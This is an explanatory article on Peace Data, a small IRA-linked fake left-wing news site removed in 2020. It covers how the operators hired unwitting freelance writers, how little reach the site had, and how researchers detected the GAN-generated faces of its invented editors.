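# Peace Data: the fake left-wing news site that hired real writers in 2020

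## What Peace Data was and how it was removed

Peace Data was a small online news outlet that published in English and Arabic at peacedata.net in 2020. It described itself as an independent, non-profit organization, took a left-wing line and listed a handful of editors on its website. The editors were fake personas with names, photographs and social media accounts, all run by the site's operators. On 1 September 2020 Facebook and Twitter announced that they had removed the outlet's accounts after a tip from the FBI. Facebook had found links between the outlet and people associated with past activity by the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian company behind a covert social media campaign around the 2016 US presidential election.

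Peace Data was a very small influence operation, meaning an effort to sway public debate while hiding who is behind it. It attracted notice because of its apparent origin and two of its methods. The operators paid real freelance writers who did not know who ran the site, and they gave the editors AI-generated faces.

### The Internet Research Agency

Yevgeny Prigozhin, a St Petersburg businessman who also led the Wagner mercenary group, founded the IRA in 2013. Its employees worked in shifts, writing posts and comments under false names. At first they wrote to drown out dissent inside Russia, and later to reach Americans. Around the 2016 election they posed as US citizens and activists with many different political views, using thousands of accounts across several platforms. Facebook later estimated that the IRA's accounts there had reached as many as 126 million people, according to the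 US special counsel's findings, as cited in Lawfare's *What the Mueller Report Tells Us About Russian Influence Operations*. In February 2018 a US grand jury indicted the company and 13 Russians.

Prigozhin long denied running the IRA. In August 2020, while Peace Data was publishing daily, he claimed in a discussion on one of his own websites that the IRA did not exist, according to The Irish Times' *Russian troll farm ploughs on even after activities exposed*. In February 2023 he said that he had invented, created and managed it. On 30 June 2023, after Wagner's failed mutiny against the Russian defense ministry, Russian outlets reported that he had closed the media group to which the IRA belonged, though he had not yet confirmed it, according to The Moscow Times' *Exiled Wagner Boss Shutters Patriot Media Group* (2023). Two weeks later, Koval (2023) reported in *Prigozhin's troll factories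 in Russia* that observers doubted the closure would end Russian trolling.

### From the first articles to the takedown

Before Facebook removed the network's accounts and pages, it gave the network to Graphika, a social media analysis company, for independent study. In *IRA Again*, Graphika's researchers Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020) reported that Peace Data had English articles with upload dates as early as 11 December 2019, almost two months before peacedata.net was registered on 6 February 2020. They traced the gap to a second domain, peacemonitor.com, which dates from 10 December 2019 and later redirected visitors to Peace Data. The operators probably published there first and then moved the articles to Peace Data.

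Peace Data opened its Twitter account on 25 December 2019 and began publishing in Arabic in April 2020. It added Facebook pages in Arabic on 15 May and in English on 20 May, and lost them little more than three months later.

The FBI alerted Facebook to the site in July, according to Nathaniel Gleicher, Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, in CNN's *After FBI tip, Facebook says it uncovered Russian meddling in US election*. The tip concerned the operators' activity outside Facebook. The company's investigators then searched for matching accounts on its service and shared what they found with the FBI and other technology companies, including Twitter. The FBI confirmed in a statement to CNN that it had provided information, but did not explain in the statement how its agents had found the site.

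The accounts disappeared in stages. Facebook's automated systems had already disabled some of the fake profiles when the company suspended its part of the network. Stubbs dates that suspension to Monday 31 August in *Facebook says it dismantles Russian influence operation*, a Reuters story published on 1 September. The dates for Twitter and LinkedIn are less certain. Nimmo and colleagues date many of those removals to "early August" in one passage, but elsewhere they say only that the editors' Twitter accounts were removed in August and the LinkedIn profiles before the end of the month. Twitter announced its five suspensions on 1 September, and press reports from that day do not say when they took effect. If the early date is right, the operators continued for several weeks after those removals, since they were still advertising for at least ten more writers on 20 August.

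Facebook acted under its policy on coordinated inauthentic behavior, its term for coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate in which fake accounts are central. The policy targets deception about who is speaking, so Facebook's decision did not depend on whether Peace Data's articles were accurate or how many people read them. When a foreign actor is behind the deception, Facebook removes everything on its platform that belongs to the operation. According to Facebook's *August 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020), the network was the hundredth the company had removed since 2017 and one of about a dozen linked to people from the IRA. Twitter also blocked links to the site.

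Peace Data stayed online for a few more days because neither company controlled the website. Its operators posted a long statement in faulty English, accusing Facebook and the FBI of trying to silence independent left-wing voices before the election. Someone using the name Bernadett Plaschil, supposedly an associate editor, denied the accusations by email but declined to speak by phone or video, according to Reuters' *Duped by Russia, freelancers ensnared in disinformation campaign*. On 7 September the operators posted a farewell article, whose headline played on an obscene Russian reading of the site's name, and shut down the site. Graphika archived the headline before the operators changed it, and reproduced it a month later in *Step into My Parler*.

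### What the site published, and for whom

Between February and August 2020 Peace Data published over 500 articles in English and over 200 in Arabic. At first the operators copied articles from better-known websites. From December 2019 to mid-January 2020 they linked to the source but left out the author's name; after that they included bylines. In these early months they copied most from Mint Press News, a US site critical of American foreign policy (32 articles), and the World Socialist Web Site (28). They also used material from the Strategic Culture Foundation, a Russian think tank, and took a few items directly from Russian, Iranian and Chinese state media.

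Somebody was choosing and editing this material by hand, not always well. An essay from the magazine *CounterPunch* about greenhouse gases and the right to dump sewage on one's lawn reappeared under a new headline that misspelled "reduce" as "reduse". In mid-March, the operators began publishing original English articles they had commissioned from freelancers, and by August these made up most of the English output.

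The site sorted its articles by theme, and the largest categories in English were armed conflicts, human rights, abuse of power, corruption and the environment. In Arabic they were human rights, wars and corruption. The Arabic articles repeatedly attacked France and its president, Emmanuel Macron, over their role in Africa. The United States was by far the most frequent subject in English. Articles described it as waging illegal wars abroad and suffering from racism, COVID-19 and inequality at home. Others covered Yemen, the Palestinians, Kashmir, and the prosecution of the WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange. Five times, the site reproduced articles alleging that the international chemical weapons inspectorate had doctored its report on a 2018 attack in Syria.

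Nimmo and colleagues found that only around 5 percent of the English articles dealt mainly with the US election or its candidates. The Bloomberg story *Acting on FBI tip, Facebook deletes small network of Russian accounts* (Wagner, 2020) reports Gleicher as saying that 5 percent of the English content was aimed at US users. That claim is hard to reconcile with the prominence of the United States in Nimmo and colleagues' count, so their narrower description is safer.

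The articles about politicians were hostile to nearly all of those in or near power. One writer accused Joe Biden and Kamala Harris of submitting to right-wing populism, and another article accused Biden of prejudice against Palestinians. The site described Donald Trump as "unstable and unhinged" and accused him of rigging the election. In Britain, it attacked both Boris Johnson, the Conservative prime minister, and Keir Starmer, the new Labour leader, whom it accused of being too centrist and exploiting the issue of antisemitism. Many people on the left sincerely hold these positions, and Nimmo and colleagues saw no sign that the freelancers were insincere. The operators' role was to select and commission the articles and decide where to promote them.

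The best evidence about that last step comes from the persona Alex Lacusta, an "associate editor" with a Facebook account. Nimmo and colleagues used CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool for tracking public posts, to list every group where Lacusta had shared Peace Data articles. Six groups referred to socialism or Democratic Socialism in their names, and four called themselves progressive. Two belonged to "DemExit", a call for voters to leave the Democratic Party and build a more left-wing alternative. Lacusta also posted in groups on the environment, police brutality, Native Americans, Venezuela, the Palestinians and Assange.

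Each post consisted of a link and a few lines, usually copied from the article, perhaps so that the operators had less English to write. The British targets were mostly supporters of Jeremy Corbyn, Starmer's predecessor. The list is probably incomplete because the platforms had removed some accounts before the researchers could study them, but it shows that the operators chose to target left-wing voters already unhappy with the Democratic and Labour leadership. Facebook named Algeria and Egypt as the main targets of the Arabic pages.

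### Size and reach

Peace Data had 13 accounts and two pages on Facebook, five accounts on Twitter, and profiles on LinkedIn. Nimmo and colleagues called it the smallest IRA-linked effort exposed by then. The table compares it with the IRA's earlier work. The older advertising and follower figures come from Lawfare, and the older tweet count from DFRLab's *#TrollTracker*, an analysis of an archive that Twitter released in 2018.

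| | IRA's earlier campaigns | Peace Data |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook accounts | 470 | 13 |
| Spending on Facebook ads | about $100,000 | about $480 |
| Followers of the largest page or group | over 300,000 | about 14,000 |
| Tweets | over nine million | 1,368 |

The comparison is rough, because the tweet archive runs from 2013 to 2018 and covers far more than one election, but the gap is very large on every line. Peace Data was also small beside its contemporaries. In the same monthly report, Facebook described a Venezuela-focused network that it linked to CLS Strategies, a US communications firm. That network's pages had about 509,000 followers, and it had spent about $3.6 million on advertising.

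Almost all of Peace Data's 14,000 Facebook followers were on the Arabic page. The English page, meant for American and British voters, had a little over 200. Even the Arabic figure is doubtful. In its first five days, that page collected 31 likes across 19 posts. One of those posts, on 19 May, covered a Franco-Algerian discussion about energy exports and received eight likes. The next day the operators reposted it with almost the same text, and it received over 9,600. Nimmo and colleagues interpreted such bursts as an attempt at false amplification, in which an operator arranges for likes to look popular. Paid promotion could also increase a post's likes overnight, and Facebook did not say what the $480 had bought. Either way, the likes are poor evidence of a loyal readership in Algeria or Egypt.

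The operators also sought the authorization required to run political advertisements in the United States, partly through real users who did not know whom they were helping. Facebook described this only as an attempt. Authorization would have let the operators pay to show political material to Americans who had never heard of their page.

On Twitter, the outlet's main account had about 3,000 followers, who mostly ignored it. The most popular of the 1,368 tweets, a link to an article on Venezuela, got 19 likes, and the most widely shared got 28 retweets, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of Twitter Takedowns Linked to Cuba, the Internet Research Agency*. The accounts mostly tweeted the site's headlines and courted other left-wing and conspiracy-minded outlets. The invented editors rarely offered opinions of their own. Only three of their tweets were neither promotion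 nor retweets, and one of those consisted of a hashtag for the Democratic convention.

The articles did little better. In *How Journalists Become an Unwitting Cog in the Influence Machine*, Wanless and Walters (2020) examined 323 of them using BuzzSumo, a tool that counts social media shares of web pages. Walters had herself written for Peace Data without knowing who ran it. Two thirds of the articles had fewer than ten shares, and 96 percent had fewer than a hundred, leaving about 13 with a hundred or more. The sample covers less than half of what the site published.

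These numbers measure visible reactions such as follows, likes and shares, not how many people read the articles or whether the articles changed their minds. Measuring persuasion would require comparing people who saw the articles with similar people who did not, and nobody did this for Peace Data. The question remains open even for the far larger campaign of 2016, partly because the platforms release too little data, as The Irish Times noted. Still, so few people followed the accounts or shared the articles that the articles are unlikely to have changed many votes by that route.

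A columnist went further in The American Conservative's *Election Meddlers Find a Scapegoat* (2020), writing that almost nobody on earth had heard of the site and that this ought to end the discussion. This is a fair point about the site's effect on voters, and Gleicher told Reuters much the same, saying that he did not want people to think of it as a large, successful campaign. However, the reason for the removal was the use of fake accounts, which does not depend on how many people had heard of the site.

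Wanless and Walters had a different reservation about low counts. An obscure story can reach a large audience in a single step if a well-known journalist, politician or publication picks it up, and this couldn't be predicted from the original site's numbers. Peace Data's operators tried to get their articles picked up this way. Left Foot Forward, a British political site, ran one as a sponsored post on 24 June and apologized for it in *A note on 'Peace Data'*. The operators also hoped to place work in the American magazines Jacobin and In These Times, but neither responded, according to The Daily Beast's *Leaked Documents Show Russian Trolls Tried to Infiltrate Left-Wing Media* (2020). They had more success with Popular Resistance, a website with roots in the Occupy movement, which republished five Peace Data articles over the summer. Its tweet of one of them, on the protests in Belarus,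 got two retweets and four likes.

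## How the freelance writers were recruited and used

More than twenty journalists around the world learned on 1 September 2020 that they had worked for a Russian influence operation, according to Wanless and Walters. Some had solid portfolios and wrote regularly for other outlets. Others were beginners, and one asked her social media followers to "like" her article so she could show she deserved a full-time job. Colin Wood, a freelancer from Binghamton, New York, was delighted to start writing for a new left-wing website, according to BBC World Service's *Disinfo wars and the all-American 'troll farm'* (2020). Several writers had lost their income because of the pandemic. One, who had just moved to London and could not find work at mainstream outlets, saw Peace Data as a fairly easy way to earn money.

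### From the first message to the payment

The operators advertised for writers on Twitter and on the freelance hiring sites Guru and Upwork. Nimmo and colleagues recovered these adverts from web caches and archives. On Guru, a supposed associate editor called Albert Popescu wanted articles on war, corruption, abuse of power and human rights violations. In the Upwork advert, posted on 20 August, the operators claimed to be in Germany and offered a fixed price of $75 per article. They wanted the freelancers "with the lowest rates", and said they always agreed themes with the author.

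They also chose writers with some care and approached them directly, mostly in private messages on Twitter and LinkedIn. Some had already written for Truthout, a left-leaning non-profit news site, and needed no persuading to take a left-wing line. A persona called Ionatan told Jacinda Chan, a journalist in California, that he had contacted her because of an article she had written for Truthout, which she had highlighted on LinkedIn. Jack Delaney, a writer in Brooklyn, heard from Peace Data shortly after one of his Truthout articles went viral, according to The Daily Beast.

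Laura Walters, a New Zealand journalist living in Britain who later studied the operation with Wanless, had lost full-time work during the pandemic. She recalled in On the Media's *How Real Journalism Gets Turned into Propaganda* that the persona Alice Schultz, Peace Data's "communications manager", wrote to her on LinkedIn that a new non-profit wanted the kind of work she already did on human rights and geopolitics. Deguara, who reported on the case for the New Zealand news site Stuff, described an ordinary-looking email exchange. Walters pitched a few ideas, Schultz picked Chinese influence in New Zealand, and they agreed on a $250 fee, a word limit and a deadline.

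The choice of a local subject fits what Schultz told one of the commissioned journalists: Peace Data preferred writers to cover the countries they lived in, supposedly for objectivity and authenticity. This also let the operators publish articles with local knowledge they lacked.

Peace Data paid its writers promptly through PayPal. The editors then asked some writers to share their articles on social media and to offer them to any mainstream outlets they had worked with.

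The known fees fell over the summer. Walters received $250 in June. In July the persona Alex Lacusta offered Delaney $200 to $250 per article, but Peace Data paid him $100. By late August the Upwork fee was $75. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and Walters was the more experienced journalist, but the operators evidently expected to find people who would work for less.

Even at these rates, the operators probably spent more on writing than on advertising. Delaney and Chan each wrote three articles and Walters wrote one. Another freelancer, Krakow, had just submitted a tenth article when the platforms exposed the site, according to Slate's *Peace Data, an apparent Russian disinformation outlet, tried to recruit me*. At $75 each, those 17 articles would have cost $1,275, compared with the roughly $480 the operators spent on Facebook ads.

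### What Delaney checked, and what he missed

Delaney was 26 and had lost his restaurant job early in the pandemic, according to CNN's *How an American who lost his job due to Covid-19*. Lacusta first messaged him on Twitter on 8 July, describing Peace Data as a young, progressive outlet looking for aspiring writers. Lacusta added that the editors liked his work and his views.

Before accepting, Delaney looked at the editors' pages on Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn, as he later wrote in CounterPunch (2020). He also read some of the published articles, which mostly agreed with his own values, and looked up their writers. They included left-wing journalists and several people with blue check marks, which then meant that Twitter had verified their identities.

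These checks were reasonable, but he could not have learned from them who owned the site. The operators had made the editors' profiles themselves. Each real writer who joined made the site look safer to the next, and the existing contributors reassured him, although they apparently knew no more about the owners than he did.

After Delaney showed interest, Lacusta cut the offer to between $100 and $150 per article and raised the possibility of a regular column. Delaney could choose his own topics, as long as they concerned opposition to war or corruption, or the environment. He accepted and wrote three articles over the summer, including one about the QAnon conspiracy theory and one about US military spending.

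On 22 July Delaney noticed that Lacusta and Popescu had very similar profile pictures, and that Popescu's account had been created only in May. Lacusta's emails sometimes lacked prepositions or confused singular and plural, but Delaney let this pass because he had known busy editors at legitimate publications to make mistakes too. His payments came from three different PayPal accounts, which he also found suspicious. He kept writing because he needed an income and a column could have been the break he was hoping for.

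On 1 September a reporter from a mainstream outlet messaged him for comment, spoke to him by phone and sent him a report on Peace Data's links to the IRA. Two days later he told CNN that he was angrier with himself than with Vladimir Putin.

Walters later recognized similar warning signs. Schultz had written from a Gmail address, insisted on PayPal and several times got Peace Data's own web address wrong. The staff's social media profiles were new and almost empty. Walters admitted she should have looked into the site more closely before accepting. Delaney had looked into it and was still fooled. Wanless and Walters now advise freelancers to find out who owns and edits an unfamiliar outlet.

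### How far the editors steered the writers

Reuters interviewed six of the writers. Some said they had received no overt political direction, while others said they had felt uncomfortable with the site's editorial line. One, who wrote about Turkey and the case of Julian Assange, said that the editors kept asking for more politics "with a particular spin" until the work was no longer a news article.

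Chan experienced both approaches. When she pitched a story about military funding, her editor wanted her to argue that the spending did not benefit people, especially minorities. She also proposed an article about the late congressman and civil rights leader John Lewis. The editor tried to turn it into one about civil liberties and mask mandates, adding that people should wear masks by choice and that elites were exploiting the population. After Chan refused, the editors let her write what she wanted and were, in her words, "really nice to me", according to Raw Story's *How Russian trolls wrecked a disabled woman's life* (2020), which summarizes a Daily Beast report.

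Walters had even more freedom. Peace Data published her article about an authoritarian state meddling in a democracy, even though it mentioned Russia's interference in the 2016 US election. In an email on 15 June, Schultz thanked her warmly and marveled at how "totalitarian countries like China (or Russia)" managed to meddle even in the strongest democracies.

These accounts can all be true. The operators had already limited the range of opinion by choosing sympathetic writers and a short list of themes, so they could leave most articles alone. The clearest complaint about spin came from someone writing about Turkey and Assange, both subjects of earlier Russian operations. The operators were presumably less interested in China's influence in New Zealand. But this explanation rests on a handful of people, most speaking just after an embarrassing discovery, and they had some reason to stress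 their independence.

The Slate article is more skeptical of the operation. Its author had turned down an invitation to write for Peace Data, then read through the site and interviewed several contributors after it was exposed. He concluded that it was less an advanced propaganda operation than a content farm, a business that turns out large amounts of cheap writing. The low fees, loose editing and search for the lowest bidders on Upwork support the comparison. However, content farms usually exist to earn advertising money, and that motive doesn't easily explain why Peace Data's operators invented a staff and promoted their articles to left-wing voters unhappy with their own parties' leaders.

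### What real writers gave the operators, and what they cost them

The most obvious benefit of hiring native speakers was fluent English in the articles. Language errors had given away earlier Russian operations, and Lacusta's private emails still contained such mistakes.

Real bylines also made the site look credible. Wanless and Walters call the writers "the camouflage" rather than the means of delivering the message. Someone who had read Walters's article on China might have thought the site was independent when they then read its article dismissing the opposition in Belarus as a Western puppet. *How foreign influence efforts are targeting journalists* (McFarland and Somerville, 2020) points out that analysts also find it harder to trace a message to a foreign actor when it reaches readers through domestic writers.

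Nimmo and colleagues noted at the time of the takedown that the operators had created a pool of witnesses by hiring real writers. The writers had also kept their messages. Reuters reviewed email correspondence with the site, Stuff saw Walters's exchange with Schultz, and The Daily Beast obtained chat logs. Much of what is known about the editors' requests comes from this material, since the fake accounts' public posts would not have revealed them. As far as is known, though, the writers did not cause the exposure. The FBI had alerted Facebook in July, and all the writers Reuters contacted said they had learned of the Russian connection only on 1 September.

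Several writers asked for anonymity because they feared for their careers. Chan, who is quadriplegic and uses a respirator, had struggled to find employers who would take her seriously. At Peace Data, she said, nobody questioned her ability. Besides writing, she worked on the site's social media and tried to get approval for it to run ads. Facebook suspended her personal account because it forbids people to complete its US authorization process for political advertising on someone else's behalf.

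She used that account to find and hire the caregivers who came to her home. She tried other websites, but nobody applied. Facebook agreed to reinstate her after The Daily Beast said it was preparing a story. The company had publicly described the freelancers as people the operation had tricked, and it was notifying those it believed the network had contacted, but at first it treated her much like an operator.

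### Placing the articles elsewhere

Peace Data had so few readers that it had good reason to seek space in established outlets. It approached Jacobin and In These Times, but neither replied. In August, Ionatan told a contributor that Jacobin, a socialist magazine, would be "tricky" and might like criticism of Kamala Harris. A contributor then submitted an article on Harris's record on disability rights. The persona Bernadett Plaschil emailed the general submissions address at In These Times to ask what it would cost to publish Peace Data's articles, although reputable news magazines don't sell space for ordinary articles.

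The approach to CounterPunch was more persistent. Over several months Lacusta sent the magazine all three of Delaney's articles, asking it to share them and looking forward to "fruitful cooperation". CounterPunch turned them down. Its managing editor, Joshua Frank, gave the emails to CNN after the takedown.

Judging by their headlines, two of Delaney's articles appeared elsewhere. Citizen Truth, an alternative news site, ran his article on QAnon on 13 August and posted it twice on Facebook, where it drew two reactions, one comment and no shares. Popular Resistance ran the article on military spending, as well as articles on US-Saudi nuclear cooperation, Venezuela and claims that the US military assassinates journalists.

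Peace Data in turn republished articles from Citizen Truth, Popular Resistance and Mint Press News in August, listing all three as "partners". Nimmo and colleagues could not establish whether any formal arrangement existed. The exchange gave Peace Data free material and associated it with names its intended readers already knew.

The sponsored post on Left Foot Forward accused the British government of refusing to condemn Turkey because of money. The editors had checked that neither the text nor the organization seemed inconsistent with their values, according to Left Foot Forward's *An update regarding a recent sponsored post*. Like Delaney's checks, this review could not reveal a hidden owner. The journalist retracted the article after Peace Data was exposed. The site left it online as a public record and promised to vet sponsors more carefully.

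The operators sometimes passed on writers' work without consulting them. One American, unnamed in Business Insider's *A Twitter DM and the promise of money*, learned only afterwards that a conspiracy blog had republished one of their articles. In other cases the operators asked contributors to place articles elsewhere themselves, note that the pieces came from Peace Data, and link to the site in their author biographies. The Daily Beast suggested that these links were also meant to improve Peace Data's search ranking, since search engines tend to rank a site higher when established sites link to it. Even an article with few readers could therefore have made Peace Data look more established.

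Frank told CNN that such operations hurt the journalists caught up in them and cast doubt on independent media, especially publications critical of the US government. The writer interviewed by Business Insider thought it plausible that the operators had wanted all along to discredit the left by letting the site be exposed as Russian. Nothing in the known correspondence supports that theory, and the operators' denials count somewhat against it. Frank's concern applies whatever the operators intended, because readers who hear that a Russian front published ordinary left-wing opinions may become suspicious of other small magazines that publish them.

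### Earlier and later cases

The covert use of journalists is much older than the IRA. During the Cold War, Soviet intelligence officers cultivated reporters, some of whom did not know whose stories they were spreading. In 1983 the KGB planted a false story in The Patriot, a small Indian newspaper, blaming the United States for AIDS. The story spread quickly after Soviet news outlets took it up in 1985. Thomas Rid, a historian of such operations, told Reuters that Russian operators seemed to be returning to old methods to stay hidden as efforts to catch them online increased.

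CounterPunch had encountered a newer version of the tactic in 2016, when a freelancer called Alice Donovan wrote for the magazine. She wrote for at least ten other online publications too, starting with articles that were not especially political, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Kremlin trolls burned across the internet as Washington debated options* (2017). As the election approached, Donovan turned against Hillary Clinton and promoted WikiLeaks. The US special counsel's investigation later identified Donovan as a persona run by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Peace Data's operators instead hired real writers for an invented publication, then tried to use their work to get into some of the same publications as Donovan.

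With Peace Data, the IRA continued to move away from writing its own material. It had already advertised for freelance writers in Russian and English in its early years. An IRA-linked network exposed in October 2019 mostly copied posts from genuine users, and another, exposed in March 2020, employed activists in Ghana to write posts. Both methods reduced the risk of telltale language errors.

Language models can now write fluent English cheaply, removing one of the main reasons to hire someone like Delaney. John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Moscow and is the subject of Newsweek's *How a fugitive Florida sheriff became a Kremlin disinformation impresario* (2024), reportedly used AI tools and a network of fake news sites to spread disinformation.

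Hired writers have not disappeared, though. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign known for imitating the websites of Western newspapers, paid writers 100,000 to 120,000 rubles a month in cash for part-time remote work, according to a former worker in explainer.one's *The Return of the "Doppelganger"*. The writers chose their own topics at first, but their managers later demanded a clear propaganda stance and sent about five "content plans" a month. The managers controlled the work much more closely than most of Peace Data's freelancers described, and the writers could hardly have missed its purpose.

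Paying for an existing audience costs far more than hiring freelance writers. In *Russia's newest tactic to inject pro-Moscow content into U.S. politics*, Klepper (2024) reported on the US indictment of two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Prosecutors alleged that they had funneled $10 million to a company in Tennessee, which paid popular right-wing influencers for their content. One received $400,000 a month, enough to pay for 4,000 articles at Delaney's rate. Two of the influencers, Tim Pool and Benny Johnson, identified the company as Tenet Media and said they had not known about its ties to RT.

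Such people have built up a following over years, which a language model that writes articles cannot supply. Pool also said nobody had told him what to say on his podcast. According to Klepper, Pool already had a long history of pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian statements, so a Russian sponsor would have had little need to direct him.

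## The computer-generated faces of the editors

The portraits of Peace Data's invented editors came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a machine-learning method introduced in 2014. By 2019, GANs could produce faces that most people would take for photographs.

### How a GAN makes a face

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of real photographs and generated images and estimates how likely each one is to be real. After each round, the training program adjusts the discriminator to reduce its errors and the generator so that its images will score higher. The first images are noise. After enough rounds, the discriminator can barely tell the generator's faces from photographs. The developers can then use the generator alone to make a new face from each new list of random numbers.

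The website thispersondoesnotexist.com, which went online in February 2019, let people get computer-generated faces without understanding the technology. It used StyleGAN, a generator from the chipmaker Nvidia, and showed a new face whenever a visitor refreshed the page. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) points out that visitors could not choose which face they got. Someone who wanted a young man with glasses had to keep refreshing until one appeared.

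The faces' eyes were at almost the same point in every picture. Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, trace this to the training photographs, a collection of portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The developers had aligned these so that the eyes, nose and mouth always fell in nearly the same place, and the generator reproduced that layout. Ordinary profile pictures vary much more, because people tilt their heads or stand to one side.

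Other flaws appeared around the edges of the face. Graphika, quoted by Rappler in 2020, explained that backgrounds vary far more than the layout of a human face. The software therefore struggled with backgrounds, and also with ears, hair and glasses.

### What Graphika found in six portraits

Nimmo and colleagues examined the portraits of six Peace Data personas. The operators had used three of them, Alex Lacusta, Albert Popescu and Alice Schultz, to recruit writers. They presented Jake Sullivan and Ali Ahmed Ghanem as the English and Arabic editors-in-chief, and Salim Mokhtari as a freelance journalist working in Arabic. When the researchers overlaid the six pictures at 35 percent opacity, the eyes lined up.

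Lacusta and Popescu both wore glasses in their pictures, which Delaney had already found suspiciously similar. In close-up, the arms of the glasses met the frame differently on the left and right, an error typical of early GANs. The researchers also listed vague and distorted backgrounds among the usual signs of a generated portrait. They concluded with "high confidence" that a GAN had made all six portraits.

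Ricker and colleagues later took 1,000 random profile pictures from Twitter and found that 35 had facial features close to the generator's standard positions. One aligned portrait proves little, but the overlay of six is stronger evidence. If real portraits matched at that rate, independently of one another, the chance of all six matching would be 0.035 to the sixth power, or about two in a billion. The real chance would be higher, since many pictures in the random sample contained no face, and a genuine newsroom might crop all its staff portraits in the same way, though cropping would not explain the glasses.

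### How the operators filled out the personas

The operators gave the same invented people accounts on several services. Lacusta was on Facebook and Twitter, Schultz and Popescu were on Twitter, and most of the supposed staff had LinkedIn profiles. Several of these profiles gave Romania as their location, and names such as Albert Popescu and Ionatan Lupul sounded Romanian, which fit Peace Data's claim to be based mainly there. Other staff supposedly lived elsewhere in Europe or in the United States. The website described Sullivan as "an American living in the Czech Republic" and showed his portrait, which did not appear on his Facebook account.

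On Facebook, Ghanem had 372 friends, Mokhtari had 117, and Sullivan had two, one of whom was Lacusta. Some of Ghanem's friends also appeared to be fake. "Jenny Moly" had an apparent GAN portrait and mostly posted links to a YouTube channel offering "emotional comfort and relaxation". "Ahaana Wilson" used a stock photograph of a model, and her profile's web address contained a different name, Vaibhav Pratapsingh. "Hadlee Martini" had replaced an apparent GAN face with a stock photograph.

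None of these three accounts did anything else to promote Peace Data. Nimmo and colleagues thought the operators had probably acquired them just to make Ghanem look more sociable. If so, whoever supplied the accounts was also already using generated faces.

Several details apart from the photographs also looked wrong. Schultz's Twitter handle was AliceSc14113509, the kind Twitter suggests to users who don't choose their own. Four of the six personas had names beginning with "Al", which the researchers could not explain. One of the network's Twitter accounts dated from 2014, long before the outlet existed, so the operators may have bought or reused it. Lacusta tweeted only from Monday to Friday, within a span of about eight hours. Those hours fit poorly with a young activist outlet whose staff supposedly lived in several countries, though a real editor might keep them too.

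### Who had used such faces before

Peace Data was the first case in which Graphika had seen accounts with known links to the IRA use AI-generated portraits. Undiscovered IRA accounts might have done so earlier, and other influence operations already had. Three more such portraits turned up a month later at NAEBC, a right-wing site.

In December 2019 Facebook removed a network promoting The Beauty of Life, an outlet that the company and outside researchers linked to the Epoch Media Group. The network had more than 900 accounts, pages and groups and had spent over $9 million on advertising, according to Ricker and colleagues. DFRLab (2019), the Atlantic Council's research group on online disinformation, studied part of the network with Graphika and named it Operation Fake Face Swarm. They found dozens of computer-generated profile pictures, the first large-scale use that either team knew of.

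Its operators created some accounts in batches, minutes apart, and used a scheduling tool to post automatically. They also took photographs from elsewhere online, sometimes without checking that the person's apparent sex matched the name. Many of their Facebook groups dealt with US politics but had managers in Vietnam. The generated pictures were more convincing than the rest of the disguise. Good Morning America's *Facebook's latest takedown has a twist* reported that "Mary Keen" looked like a real woman until the analysts examined her neckline and the background.

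Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network that spread clumsy political videos, began using computer-generated faces in the summer of 2020. *Spamouflage Goes to America* (Nimmo, François and colleagues, 2020) described accounts with GAN portraits that praised the network's videos on YouTube and shared them on Twitter, where such accounts typically had zero to five followers. The researchers tested for GAN images by overlaying eight portraits from each platform, and the eyes aligned in both sets. They warned that better GANs might soon make this test useless.

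Both networks used generated faces to pose as large numbers of people. Peace Data needed only a few, for editors who would email writers, negotiate fees and ask for changes to articles. Its personas therefore had to withstand closer attention, at least from the writers, than a commenter under a video.

The practice spread quickly. Later in September 2020, Graphika identified 12 suspected GAN portraits in a Chinese network that Facebook had removed, and said that the tactic had "exploded in the last year", according to The Next Web (2020). In December, Facebook took down 663 Facebook accounts and 388 Instagram profiles in Argentina, some of which used generated faces and stock photographs, according to DFRLab's *Facebook removes inauthentic assets using AI-generated faces in Argentina* (2021). In 2022, generated faces appeared in more than two-thirds of the influence operations that Facebook's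 parent company, Meta, found and removed, according to OPB's *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations* (2022). This figure counts operations rather than accounts, so it includes any network that used even a few such pictures.

### Why use a face that belongs to nobody

A reverse image search can expose a stolen photograph by finding other copies of it on the web. The researchers used one to trace Hadlee Martini's portrait to a stock model. A newly generated face has no earlier copies, so someone checking an editor's portrait this way would find nothing and might take that as a sign that the portrait was genuine.

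People are also bad at spotting such faces. Ricker and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants labeled profiles in a Twitter-like setting as real or fake and were right 48.9 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. In another study, participants decided whether to accept connection requests from LinkedIn profiles with generated faces or text. Even those the researchers had warned about fake accounts accepted 43 percent of the requests. Peace Data's operators approached several of their writers on LinkedIn, so the portraits may well have helped there.

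The portraits helped much less against investigators. They had not kept the FBI or Facebook from noticing the operation, and Nimmo and colleagues wrote that such pictures did "little to mask other behavioral clues". Once Graphika had the network, the portraits became evidence against it, because their matching eyes connected six personas, whereas a stolen photograph can expose one. The operators also couldn't use a portrait for a video call, which may be why the persona Bernadett Plaschil declined one with Reuters.

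### How common the faces are, and how hard to find

For several years the evidence about synthetic profile pictures came mostly from individual takedowns. Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, collected 1,420 Twitter accounts that used them. Of these, 1,066 belonged to one group that amplified posts from the same set of users, including Elon Musk, Fox News and the US president. Another 246 replied to people with fake screenshots of Musk's posts that led to scams. Two annotators agreed that about 60 percent of the pictures had clear defects, so the other 40 percent or so would have been hard to identify from flaws alone.

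To estimate how common such accounts were, the researchers used software to locate both eyes in each picture and measure how far each eye lay from its usual GAN position. They scored each picture by adding the two distances and dividing by 2√2, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. They treated any score below 0.02 as suspicious, a threshold that caught 99.4 percent of the known fakes.

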